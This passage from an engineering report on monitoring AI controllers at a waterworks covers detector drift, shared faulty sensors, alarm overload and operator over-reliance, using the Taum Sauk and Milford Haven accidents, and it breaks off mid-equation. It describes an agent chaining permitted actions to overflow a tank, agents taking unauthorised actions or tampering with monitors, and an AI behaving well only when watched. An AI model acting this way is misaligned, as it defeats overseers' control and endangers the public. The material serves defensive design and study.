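Detectors that learn from data can also come to treat a fault as normal. Suppose the supplier updates the tank's AI every week, and each version fills the tank 1 cm higher at night than the one before, because its reward favors cheap power and gives little weight to the space left below the rim. Engineers refit the detector every two weeks to the latest two weeks of data, as Yamanaka and colleagues did at the Japanese wastewater plant. The nightly peak is never more than about 3 cm above the detector's current average. If the peaks normally have a standard deviation of 5 cm, the three-sigma limit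 is 15 cm above that average. After 50 weeks, the peak has risen from 2.0 to 2.5 m and sets off the high alarm, with no earlier warning from the detector.

A remedy is to keep the first model as a fixed reference and compare each refitted model with it. An average over 14 nights varies much less than a single peak, so a limit of 5 cm on the change in that average would reveal the gradual change in level within about two months. However, a fixed reference becomes outdated. The detector that Koistinen and colleagues trained on 2015 data raised about ten times as many false alarms in 2017, so someone has to decide which changes to accept.

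Engineers have little guidance for that decision. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners still lack an agreed baseline for an AI's performance and thresholds for how much deviation should trigger a review. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report as NIST AI 800-4. The report also names drift as a barrier to monitoring, and one of the practitioners consulted asked how to tell when a model has become stale.

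A detector can also miss a fault that was present when engineers recorded normal operation. If the valve on the old filling line was already leaking then, the residuals averaged 1 cm, and the detector treats 1 cm as normal. When a mechanic repairs the valve, the residuals fall to zero, and a CUSUM chart would raise an alarm after about ten readings. Engineers can avoid this by checking, before they use the detector, that the learned average is zero, as the water balance requires.

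An AI's decisions have no such balance to check them against. A detector trained on the AI's commands treats whatever the AI did during the recording as normal. If the recording includes nights when the AI ordered 61% at a level of 2.5 m, the detector will accept that order in future. To prevent this, someone would have to label past decisions as sound or unsound. Rao and colleagues report that such reference data, called ground truth, are also missing. They cite research showing that labels for AI systems in use are often late, expensive or unavailable.

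A new but legitimate way of running the plant causes false alarms first and missed faults later. Suppose the waterworks closes off half of the tank for a week of cleaning, which reduces the floor area from 200 to 100 m². When 40 m³ per hour more flows in than out, the level rises 4 cm in six minutes, but the detector still predicts 2 cm. It raises alarms all week, so operators will probably mute it and miss a valve that starts to leak. The week is also more dangerous, because the half metre between the high alarm and the rim holds 50 m³ instead of 100 and fills in half the time. An engineer can correct the water balance by entering the new floor area, but a neural network needs new training data, which don't exist until the plant has run that way for some time.

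### When the AI and its monitor share a sensor

Suppose the tank's level sensor has slipped on its bracket and reads 0.3 m low, so it reports 2.2 m when the water is at 2.5 m. The demand forecast is 140 and the price is 20. The AI orders 73%, with Shapley values of −8 for level, +22.5 for demand and +8.5 for price, just as it did when the water was at 2.2 m. The explanation is faithful to what the AI computed, but the level reading was wrong. With the correct reading, the AI would have ordered 61%.

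The residual looks right too. The software predicts each level from the previous reading, which is also 0.3 m low:

residual = (true level − 0.3) − (previous true level − 0.3 + change due to the flows)

The two errors cancel, so the residual stays close to zero. The residual shows the error only while the sensor is slipping. A sudden 30 cm drop makes the next residual −30 cm, which triggers an alarm on any chart. If the bracket gives way over several weeks, the same error is spread over thousands of readings and can't be distinguished from the ordinary scatter.

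The high alarm uses the same faulty sensor, so it sounds when the water is actually at 2.8 m. On the night when the town uses 90 m³ per hour instead of the forecast 140, the AI doesn't slow the pump enough until the sensor reads 2.9 m. The water would be at 3.2 m by then, so the tank overflows first. When the alarm sounds, the operator has about 100 minutes before the overflow, but the screen shows half a metre of room when only 20 cm is left.

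A second level sensor would reveal the error, provided that it doesn't hang from the same bracket.

### Taum Sauk: three sensors in one loose pipe

In 2005 the hilltop reservoir at AmerenUE's Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri overflowed and failed after its level sensors read too low. No AI was involved. The plant stored energy by pumping water up to the reservoir and later letting it run back down through turbines. The reservoir had no spillway to carry off excess water, so the plant relied on instruments and operators to stop the pumps in time.

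The company lined the reservoir in 2004 to reduce leakage and installed new level instruments. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), who investigated the failure for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describe the design in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*. Three pressure sensors hung in one plastic pipe, and the control system used the average of their readings. Nobody anchored the pipe to the concrete, because bolts would have pierced the new liner. Averaging gives some protection when one sensor fails, but these three moved together with the pipe, an example of a common-cause failure.

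The company had several warnings, according to FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006). On 25 September 2005, strong winds drove waves over the reservoir wall. Two days later, employees estimated that the sensors were off by 0.4 feet (12 cm) and added that amount to the readings. In early October they found that the pipe had bowed about 3 feet (0.9 m) to one side. This had lifted the sensors, so they had less water above them and read too low. The company lowered the levels at which the pumps stopped automatically, by 2 feet (0.6 m) for the last pump. Staff compared the readings with a visible gauge only once a week, and the company put off the repair until spring.

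By December the error was twice as large as that margin. Another pressure gauge, on the pipe that carried water between the reservoir and the power plant, could also indicate the reservoir level when the water in the pipe was still. Hendron and colleagues give two pairs of readings from 13 December, in feet above sea level:

| Time | Reservoir sensors | Gauge at the power plant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
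| 5:50 | 1,591.68 | 1,595.88 | 4.20 |
| 7:20 | 1,581.52 | 1,585.71 | 4.19 |
| Fall in level | 10.16 | 10.17 | |

The instruments' water level readings differed by 4.2 feet (1.3 m), but their measurements of how far the level had fallen matched to a hundredth of a foot. A detector that only compared changes in level with the flow would therefore have missed the error. A chart of the difference between the instruments would have shown it, because their readings had matched closely from January to March. The gauge at the power plant was less accurate than the reservoir sensors and gave no usable level while the pumps ran, but a 4-foot error was still large enough to show up.

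Early the next morning, an operator stopped the last pump just before it would have stopped automatically. Compared with the lowest point of the wall, the levels were:

| | Height |
|---|---|
| Water level on the operators' screens | 1.0 m below |
| Automatic stop for the last pump | 0.9 m below |
| Backup probes as first installed | 0.3 m and 0.2 m below |
| Backup probes on the day | 0.1 m and 0.2 m above |
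| Estimated true water level | 0.2 m above |

The two backup probes did not depend on the pressure sensors. They were supposed to stop the pumps when water touched them. But staff had raised them to "avoid spurious trips", as FERC puts it, and had changed the program so that both had to be wet for a minute, where originally one was enough. At their new height, the probes could not act until the reservoir overflowed. FERC's pumping figures imply that at their original height they would have stopped the pump more than ten minutes before the water reached the top of the wall.

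FERC estimates that water ran over the wall for about 21 minutes, while the Association of State Dam Safety Officials puts it at six to seven minutes. The overflow washed away the rock beneath the wall, and about 5.4 million m³ of water escaped within 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a house and much of a state park, and injured five people.

A better detector might not have prevented this failure. Water Power Magazine reports that staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission called it entirely avoidable, because the company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable. But the company believed that its lower settings were enough, and a daily comparison with the gauge at the power plant could have shown that they were not. An AI in charge of the pumps would have received the same low reading, and an attribution would have correctly listed that reading as a reason to keep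 pumping.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An AI agent could make the tank overflow without a faulty sensor or a forbidden action. Suppose an agent at the waterworks is allowed to take sensors out of service for calibration and to raise the tank's setpoint to 2.4 m when power is cheap. One night it does both. While the level sensor is out of service, the control system keeps using its last reading, 2.0 m. The PLC compares that reading with the new setpoint and raises the pump speed by 40 percentage points, which adds 80 m³ per hour. The reading doesn't change, so the pump doesn't slow down, and the tank overflows within two and a half hours. The high alarm uses the same frozen reading, so it doesn't sound.

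Both actions are on the agent's list of permitted actions, and each appears in the logs on many ordinary nights. A rule could forbid setpoint changes while the level sensor is out of service, but someone has to foresee the combination. An agent with 20 permitted actions can combine them in 190 pairs or 6,840 sequences of three different actions. Rules about the state of the plant are easier to write. For example, a rule that stops the pump when the level reading is more than ten minutes old covers every sequence that ends with a frozen reading.

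Standard security rules can miss an AI agent that goes beyond its task while staying within a system's normal parameters, because they look for volume, speed or known attack patterns, according to SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program*. The article recommends comparing each agent's actions with a register of what that agent is supposed to do.

Gartner analyst Craig Porter predicted at a 2026 conference that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of a company's own policies, including misguided AI behaviour, rather than from attacks (TechTarget, *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*). His forecast covers businesses in general, so it's weak evidence about plants, but it is a reason not to monitor agents only with tools that look for intruders.

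Governments have also begun to address agents in critical infrastructure. In spring 2026, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the risks listed in the guidance include an agent's privileges, its behaviour, and the structure of the system around it. The agencies advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and monitor them rigorously.

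### What practitioners told NIST is missing

The gaps that NIST AI 800-4 lists come from a review of 87 papers and from three workshops in April and May 2025, which about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten US agencies attended. The report therefore records what practitioners find difficult and doesn't test any monitoring method. It focuses on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, so it applies more directly to an agent at the waterworks than to a small pump controller.

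One barrier is that organisations scatter their logs across many systems. For the tank's agent, the calibration might appear in the maintenance database, the setpoint change in the supervisory system, and the pump speed in the PLC's records. Someone who read only one of these records would miss the dangerous combination. Rao and colleagues also cite research showing that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant. Investigators may then struggle to tell which action came first.

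Limited access to the model and its data creates another gap, because developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information. In an experiment that Rao and colleagues cite, teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. A plant owner who buys a finished AI product is likely to be in that team's position.

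Methods for detecting deception are also lacking. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that an AI might behave well only when it is being watched. This seems unlikely in a controller that receives a level, a forecast and a price, since none of these reveals whether anyone is watching. It is more plausible in an agent based on a language model, which may be able to read documents or logs that describe the monitoring.

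Even when a monitor works, its owner may not know how to respond. One participant said it was unclear what the plan is when a monitor detects an anomaly.

NIST held another workshop in May 2026, on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. It published the results in November as IR 8621. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that participants doubted whether conventional monitoring of networks, individual computers and user identities would catch unauthorised actions by agents or changes in a model's behaviour. Cutting off one computer may not contain an agent that can use several connected tools. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

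The report lists "reasoning-layer telemetry" as a technical priority, meaning records of an AI system's reasoning and execution as well as network activity. Such records would help an investigation, but a language model's stated reasoning can leave out what drove its action.

According to MeriTalk, another government technology news site, IR 8621 also acknowledges that a technically secure system can cause harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. NIST plans to revise its incident response guidance, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. It also plans to examine what AI systems should log. The plan has no deadlines, so owners who install agents now can't wait for it to be carried out.

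### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents with AI agents. The title uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, not only machines more capable than people. An executive order told US agencies to use that term, or SI, in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

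The practices define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that undermine an operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only measures that limit the agent's task or ensure human oversight, including implicit ones. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. According to the National Law Review, the document's examples include unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, so the definition could apply to a pump or a valve. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one.

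The definition covers only some of the ways in which an AI could make the tank overflow:

| What happens at the tank | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| An agent with permission only to read data starts the pump on its own initiative. | Yes, if the action is significant |
| An attacker hides an instruction in a maintenance note, and the agent follows it and starts the pump. | No, because the practices treat the action as instructed |
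| The AI controller overfills the tank because of a wrong forecast or a faulty sensor. | Probably not, because it is doing the task it was given |
| An agent combines two permitted actions and the tank overflows. | Unclear; it depends on whether the combination broke an implicit policy |

A plant that recorded only control incidents would miss many unsafe decisions. The owner should also log every case in which an AI's command brought the process close to a limit, whatever the cause.

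The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The Vanguard USA reports that CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. For detection, the agencies recommend defining what each agent may do, preventing agents from tampering with monitors or logs, and monitoring the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They also suggest placing decoys where an agent would find them only if it had left its permitted area. A plant could adopt most of these practices, but an engineer couldn't use them to determine which pump speeds are unsafe.

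TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. He recommends relying on logs written by the system that receives the agent's commands. Mitiga could profit from this advice, but the advice suits a plant well because a PLC can record each command it receives without relying on the agent's report of its own actions.

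No publicly documented incident involving an AI agent appears to have reached operational technology. According to TechRadar, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, all during training or evaluation, and about half affected an outside party. The named victims include the AI platform Hugging Face, an Australian government health portal and US State Department forms, but no operator of a plant or power grid. This evidence isn't conclusive, because several affected companies remain unnamed and some cases were discovered late. One developer took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

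## Do explanations and alarms help the people in the control room?

When the tank's high alarm sounds, the operator has to notice it, judge whether the water really is at 2.5 m, decide whether to leave the AI in charge, and act, for instance by switching the pump to manual control and slowing it down. Any of these steps can fail. The operator may miss the alarm because thirty others are sounding, wrongly blame the sensor, or understand the danger but no longer know how to run the pump by hand.

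An alarm helps people notice a problem, and an explanation may help them judge it. A recommendation from an AI adviser also proposes a decision, which saves time when the recommendation is right but lets the operator act without judging the problem. A useful test therefore has to measure both how fast operators respond and how often they accept bad advice.

### How many alarms can one person handle?

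Plants had too many alarms long before they had AI, and engineers have agreed on rough limits. The best known come from the International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2 and from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). Emerson's *Make some alarming moves* gives the average rates in ISA-18.2. *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), draws on ISA-18.2 and Publication 191 and defines an alarm flood.

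| Condition | Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Equivalent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely acceptable, on average | 1 | 144 |
| Maximum manageable, on average | 2 | 288 |
| A flood begins | More than 10 | |
| A flood ends | Fewer than 5 | |

The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 all set the long-term maximum at 12 new alarms an hour. The committees based this figure largely on the practical experience of participating companies, so it is a sensible starting point but not a measured limit of human attention.

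A day with 144 alarms meets the stricter target even if 100 of them arrive within ten minutes, so engineers also count these bursts, called floods. If successive ten-minute periods bring 3, 14, 8, 6 and 4 alarms, the flood begins in the second period and ends only in the fifth, when the count drops below five. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives an example target of less than 1% of the time in flood, or about 14 minutes a day.

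Many control rooms have missed these targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) covers 37 operator consoles in a study for the refining and petrochemicals industry. In normal operation, about a third of the consoles averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes, about a quarter averaged one to two, and the remaining 40% or so exceeded the manageable rate. *Chemical Engineering* describes thousands of alarms a day as common in chemical plants.

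An anomaly detector adds its alarms to the ones a plant already has. The three-sigma charts on 50 sensors described earlier would raise about 195 false alarms a day, which alone exceeds the acceptable total of 144. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI increase operators' mental load and distract them, and may lead to further human error.

IChemE's definition of an alarm, an indication of a problem that requires the operator to act, suggests a partial remedy. When the CUSUM chart detects the leaking valve, the water level is still well below the high alarm and the operator has nothing urgent to do. The software could send that finding to the maintenance team without sounding an alarm in the control room. Setting priorities also helps, but a detector that marks every anomaly as urgent would soon make the top category useless. The targets in Emerson's example are about 80% low-priority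 alarms, 15% medium and 5% high.

### The alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Engineers often cite the accident as the standard case of alarm overload, though no AI was involved. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by the British safety regulator HSE, concludes that too many alarms during the emergency made the operators' response less effective.

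The alarms were only part of the problem. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. The graphics on the control panel didn't give the operators the overview of the process they needed, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators might have noticed more, but the control system would still have shown them the wrong valve position.

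As with the low readings at Taum Sauk, an attribution would have listed the false position without correcting it. But in the tank example, an overview screen showing the inflow, outflow and level together would let an operator see that no water is passing through a supposedly open outlet. The physical checks described earlier make the same comparison automatically.

### An AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant

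Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an adviser in a simulated control room. The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 47 participants worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each:

- The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
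- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator switches to a backup that starts slowly, and meanwhile reduces the pump's power so that the tank pressure falls less quickly.
- A temperature control fails, and more cooling water doesn't help. While a field operator works on the fault, the control-room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating, with many alarms active.

Both groups had an alarm list and written procedures on screen, and one group also had a box with the AI's suggestions. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge and physical equations predicted the failure, identified its root cause (often before the alarm), and selected the relevant procedure steps. A reinforcement-learning model then supplied the exact value to enter. The operator had to acknowledge the suggestion and carry it out by hand.

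| Measure | Group with the AI, compared with the group without |
|---|---|
| Time to the first action, the last action and recovery | Shorter |
| Number of alarms, and of process screens opened | Lower |
| Agreement with the written procedure | Higher |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situational awareness | Lower |
| Recovery of the plant, and seriousness of the consequences | About the same |
| Overall performance | Lower |

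Situational awareness means knowing what the process is doing and where it is heading. The drop contradicts the abstract, which reports an increase, while the results section describes awareness as "effectively lower" with the AI. Eye tracking showed that during critical alarms, people with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures, which may explain the drop. They may have responded faster partly because they spent less time looking at the rest of the plant.

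The row on overall performance is harder to interpret. Abbas and colleagues define this measure in one place by recovery time, on which the AI group did better, and in another by how correctly participants stabilised the system. Their group sizes, 23 and 25, also add up to 48 people, not 47. The safest reading is that the AI made people faster and less burdened but did not improve the outcome for the plant. The support was weakest in the scenario with many alarms, when operators needed it most. The researchers observed that participants with the AI had difficulty recovering the plant and following the AI's recommendations precisely.

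The experiment also couldn't show whether people would accept bad advice, because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's values as ideal and scored participants by how closely they followed those values. They varied only whether people received the suggestion box, which combined a cause, a procedure and a number, so comparing the groups doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation. Within the AI group, participants who found the suggestions more explainable also had better situational awareness. But better awareness could have made the suggestions seem more explainable, since someone who understands the plant will find advice about it easier to follow.

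Abbas and colleagues also summarise a nuclear power experiment with more favourable results, in which 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal condition. A support system reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25% and raised the accuracy of their decisions by 18%. This study also tested the support system as a whole, and its researchers stressed that too much information would make decisions worse.

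### Trust is not accuracy

Developers of alarms that come with explanations often promise that operators will trust the software more, which is an improvement only if the software is reliable. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a University of Bristol project that added SHAP, LIME and similar methods to detectors for the SWaT test plant. The article presents greater operator trust as a benefit, and an outside expert quoted in it expects more accurate and efficient decisions. It describes tests on recorded attacks, but none in which operators used the explanations to make decisions.

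*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, measures trust and reliance separately. It uses a questionnaire for trust. For reliance, software records each person's decision before and after they see the AI's output. The researchers can then calculate how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right rejected wrong advice. A fall in the second rate is a sign of over-reliance.

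Suppose a waterworks operator makes 200 decisions in this way. In 120 of them, both the operator's first judgement and the AI's advice are right, and in 20 both are wrong. In 40 only the AI is right, and in the last 20 only the operator is. On their own, the operator would be right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. Suppose explanations then have this effect:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
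|---|---|---|
| Operator wrong, switches to correct advice (of 40) | 30 | 36 |
| Operator right, holds out against wrong advice (of 20) | 8 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions (of 200) | 158 (79%) | 160 (80%) |

Accuracy rises by one percentage point, and the operator probably feels more confident. But the operator now abandons a correct judgement 16 times instead of 12. If one of those four extra mistakes overflows the tank, the gain in average accuracy hardly makes up for it. A supplier who reports only accuracy, or only trust, would not reveal the extra mistakes.

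Experiments have found that explanations can both help and hurt people's performance. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looked for faults with the help of an AI, and the explanations highlighted the area the AI had classified as faulty. The explanations improved performance when the AI was right, but worsened it or made no difference when the AI was wrong, which offset the gains. The task is closer to factory inspection than to control-room work, but plant owners should still worry about this pattern, because operators are most needed when the AI is wrong.

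The researchers found little evidence that people accepted the AI's output blindly, since people did not overlook more faults when the AI missed one and highlighted nothing. The only possible sign of high trust was a small one. People agreed faster with the AI's correct "no fault" decisions when the system could give explanations, even though there was nothing to highlight. Wrong advice can therefore do harm even when people don't accept it blindly, for example by drawing their attention to the wrong place.

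*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) shows that the design of an explanation matters. The study compared four groups on a difficult task: 85 people saw only the AI's prediction, 85 saw a highlighted explanation, 85 saw a written one, and 31 saw an explanation designed to make any mistake by the AI very easy to spot. The easier a mistake was to spot, the less often people accepted it. The study found no lower limit to this effect, which suggests that people stop following an AI when they know it is wrong.

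The last comparison was exploratory, and its participants were recruited from an online platform and were not operators. Explanations are also harder to design for a plant. Researchers who plan an AI's mistakes know exactly what an explanation has to make obvious, but plant software has no such list of mistakes to work from. It can still show the AI's main reason next to an independent measurement. On the night of the wrong forecast, the operator can't check "+22.5 from demand" against anything, but can see the error immediately in "Forecast demand 140, metered demand 90".

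*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory workers and AI, makes the related criticism that data scientists can interpret SHAP and LIME scores, but factory operators can rarely act on them. In its example, a system that detects tired workers, SHAP identified the movement of a chest sensor and the maximum heart rate as the main predictors, and a dashboard displayed a continuous fatigue score. The dashboard did not turn the score into an instruction, such as which workstation to relieve. A similar list of scores in the tank's control room would leave the operator to work out whether +22.5 for demand is a reason to slow the pump.

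These results also bear on human approval, a common safeguard. In Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), Michael Hoffman of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, recommends that a person approve safety-related changes proposed by an AI. Approval adds protection only if that person can recognise a bad change. An approval screen with the proposed setpoint, an attribution and a button would recreate the conditions under which people accept wrong advice.

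### Explanations for investigators and auditors

Defenders of explanations can reply that a night shift is the wrong place to judge them, because an engineer who commissions a controller, audits it or investigates an accident has days to test an explanation before acting on it. CISA and ASD's ACSC partly support this view. They warn that an AI that is hard to explain is also hard to audit, and that regulations may require an audit trail of its decisions even where producing one is difficult.

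Three cases described earlier fit the argument. The Yokkaichi engineers reviewed their model before it controlled the valves, LIME exposed the flawed text classifier, and LEMNA produced better results when it had the exact start time of a manipulation. An investigator can often establish that time from the records, but software that explains a live alarm can't.

An investigator can also rerun the AI with different inputs. If the slipped sensor had led to an overflow, entering the true level would lower the order only to 61%, so the investigator would learn that repairing the sensor isn't enough. The original shares didn't show this. To allow such a rerun, the waterworks has to keep the AI's inputs and the version of the model that ran that night. If the supplier has since updated the model and the old version is gone, the investigator would be testing a different controller.

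These cases show that explanations can help a reviewer, but not how often. Researchers could learn more by giving two groups of engineers the same controller with several planted faults, letting only one group use explanations, and counting the faults each group finds and the sound behaviour it wrongly rejects. The group without explanations should still be able to run the model with chosen inputs, because trying a range of water levels might reveal most of the faults without any attribution.

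### Who can still run the plant by hand?

An operator who correctly rejects the AI's advice still has to control the process. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust the valves 32 times per eight-hour shift, but the AI now makes those adjustments. After four years, a recent recruit may never have run the column by hand. The AI may also leave operators less familiar with the plant, since people who had it in the formaldehyde experiment opened fewer process screens and so had less reason to explore.

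Only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, a figure often used to illustrate this problem. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition cited it in a November 2026 report on AI-powered attacks, according to the technology blog The IT Nerd (2026). SANS presented the survey that month in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*.

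In Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), another 34% of the 696 practitioners surveyed said their organisations were partially capable of sustaining safe production in critical processes without the central control system, and 40% didn't know. Losing that system is a much harder test than losing only the AI. If the tank's AI fails, a PID loop can take over the pump, and the operator still has screens and alarms. The answers are also self-assessments by people thinking about cyberattacks, and they don't show that AI has eroded anyone's skill. A plant may be unable to run by hand simply because it has too few people to turn the valves.

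Security chiefs were more confident than the practitioners. All who answered expected the plant to keep running if attackers compromised all of its office IT, and 62% expected to manage temporarily on manual controls. Help Net Security contrasts their confidence with the practitioners' doubts, but the two groups answered different questions. A plant that could manage for only a day would count as a success under the security chiefs' question but not under the practitioners'. SANS also cautions that the sample of security chiefs was smaller. An earlier SANS survey found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. That doesn't contradict the 15%, since a plan may cover only a few hours.

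That 40% didn't know is perhaps the most useful finding, because an owner can act on it. According to Help Net Security, leaders required IT security staff to take part in 83% of their discussion-based cyberattack exercises, but plant managers and frontline engineers and operators in only 58%. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that SANS advises owners to test their plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant manually.

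More plants will need such tests as AI spreads. In a separate SANS survey on AI threats, also reported by Help Net Security, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands to control systems, and respondents weren't sure about another 26%. Where respondents weren't sure, operators may not know that there is an AI to take over from.

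CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training that maintains staff's manual skills while the AI is in use, and clear procedures for intervening. They also recommend that staff practise checking the AI against other evidence, including their own senses and separate vibration, temperature or voltage readings. At the waterworks, operators could run the pump themselves for one shift a month and compare the level on the screen with a gauge on the tank wall. The waterworks would miss some cheap electricity during that shift, but the owner would have a chance to find a slipped sensor.

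## What should happen when a monitor fires, and how far may safety depend on it?

A monitor helps only if a person or an automated system responds in time. Responses range from sounding an alert to stopping a pump, and a stronger response isn't always safer.

In the week when the waterworks has closed half of the tank for cleaning, the remaining floor area is 100 m². One night, with the water at 2.2 m, the AI's software freezes and its last order of 73% stays in force. The pump delivers 146 m³ per hour and the town uses 86. The extra 60 m³ per hour raises the level by 1 cm a minute, so the tank overflows after 80 minutes.

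### From an alert to a shutdown

An alert is the mildest response. It leaves the AI in control and depends on an operator who may be handling thirty other alarms.

The software can also hold the last safe setpoint, ignoring the AI's new orders and keeping the last one that passed its checks. This works if the AI only enters a target level and a PID loop runs the pump, because the loop keeps correcting the pump speed. If the AI orders the speed itself, holding the last order reproduces the fault just described, with the pump stuck at 73% while the tank fills. Owners should find out whether a supplier's "hold" function holds the target level or the pump speed.

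A clamp passes the AI's orders on but cuts them to a permitted range. The rule mentioned earlier, no more than 40% above 2.5 m, limits the inflow to 80 m³ per hour, so the level falls as long as the town uses 86. But if the town uses only 30 in the small hours, the tank still overflows an hour after the water passes 2.5 m. A better clamp takes account of the outflow and the room left in the tank:

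highest permitted inflow = metered outflow + floor area × (3.0 m − level) / 1 hour

At a level of 2.2 m and an outflow of 86 m³ per hour, the clamp permits an inflow of 166, so the AI's order of 146 passes. Above 2.4 m the clamp starts to reduce the order, and at 2.9 m it permits only 96. At the current rate, the remaining room would always take at least another hour to fill, so the level rises more and more slowly and never reaches the rim. Control engineers call this method a control barrier function. It works only if the level and outflow readings are right and demand doesn't drop sharply between updates. The software should also report every order it reduces, because otherwise the clamp can hide a bad controller for months.

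Switching to the fallback removes the AI from control. On the tank, a PID loop takes over, and the waterworks loses the savings from cheap electricity. The switch can cause a sudden change in pumping, because one PID term adds up past errors and that total may be meaningless after months on standby. To prevent this, engineers normally make the idle loop track the AI's commands.

A shutdown stops the pump and prevents the overflow, but the 220 m³ in the tank lasts the town only about two and a half hours. A waterworks or a power grid can't safely stay shut down the way a tank of dangerous liquid usually can, so its owner has to plan for what follows a shutdown.

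How strong a response an alarm justifies depends on how often such alarms are true. If a response reliably prevents the accident, it is worth making automatic when

precision × cost of the accident > (1 − precision) × cost of an unnecessary response

Suppose only 1% of a detector's alarms are true, as in the earlier example with rare faults, and an overflow costs 100,000 euros, so the left side is 1,000 euros. If an unnecessary night on the PID loop adds 50 euros to the electricity bill, the right side is about 50 euros and switching to the loop is worthwhile. If the response is instead a shutdown that costs 20,000 euros when unnecessary, the right side is 19,800 euros and the shutdown isn't worthwhile. However, a detector with a hundred false alarms a week would keep the AI switched off almost permanently, so the owner would have to improve the detector or stop using the AI. An automatic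 shutdown should depend on a measured limit, preferably from a separate sensor, rather than on an anomaly score.

Someone should also find the cause of the alarm before the AI regains control, even if the alarm has cleared. The PID loop brings the level back to 2.0 m whether or not anyone has repaired the AI, so an automatic return could start the same fault again.

### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

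*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. The arrangement, called Simplex, combines a high-performance controller that engineers don't trust, a simple controller that they do, and a rule for switching between them. The untrusted controller runs the process as long as the trusted one could still bring it back to a safe state. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose flight computer had a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

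On the tank, the AI is the untrusted controller and the PID loop is the trusted one. To set the switching level, an engineer has to assume the worst the AI could do before the next check. With the pump at 100% and no outflow, 200 m³ per hour enters the tank. The level can then rise by 20 cm between two readings six minutes apart. If the pump takes four minutes to run down, the level rises by about another 7 cm. The switch therefore has to come at or below

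3.0 m − 0.20 m − 0.07 m = 2.73 m

If the engineer set the switching level at 2.9 m instead, a reading of 2.89 m would leave the AI in charge for another six minutes, and the tank could overflow even if the trusted controller worked perfectly. Reading the level every minute would raise the highest safe switching level to 2.90 m, so more frequent checks let the AI stay in control over a wider range of levels.

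A pole balanced on a moving cart shows the problem more starkly. Once the pole leans past a certain angle, the motor isn't strong enough to bring it upright, whichever controller is in charge. For processes that follow linear equations, engineers can calculate the recoverable region. They describe the state by a list x of deviations from the target and look for a function

V(x) = xᵀ P x

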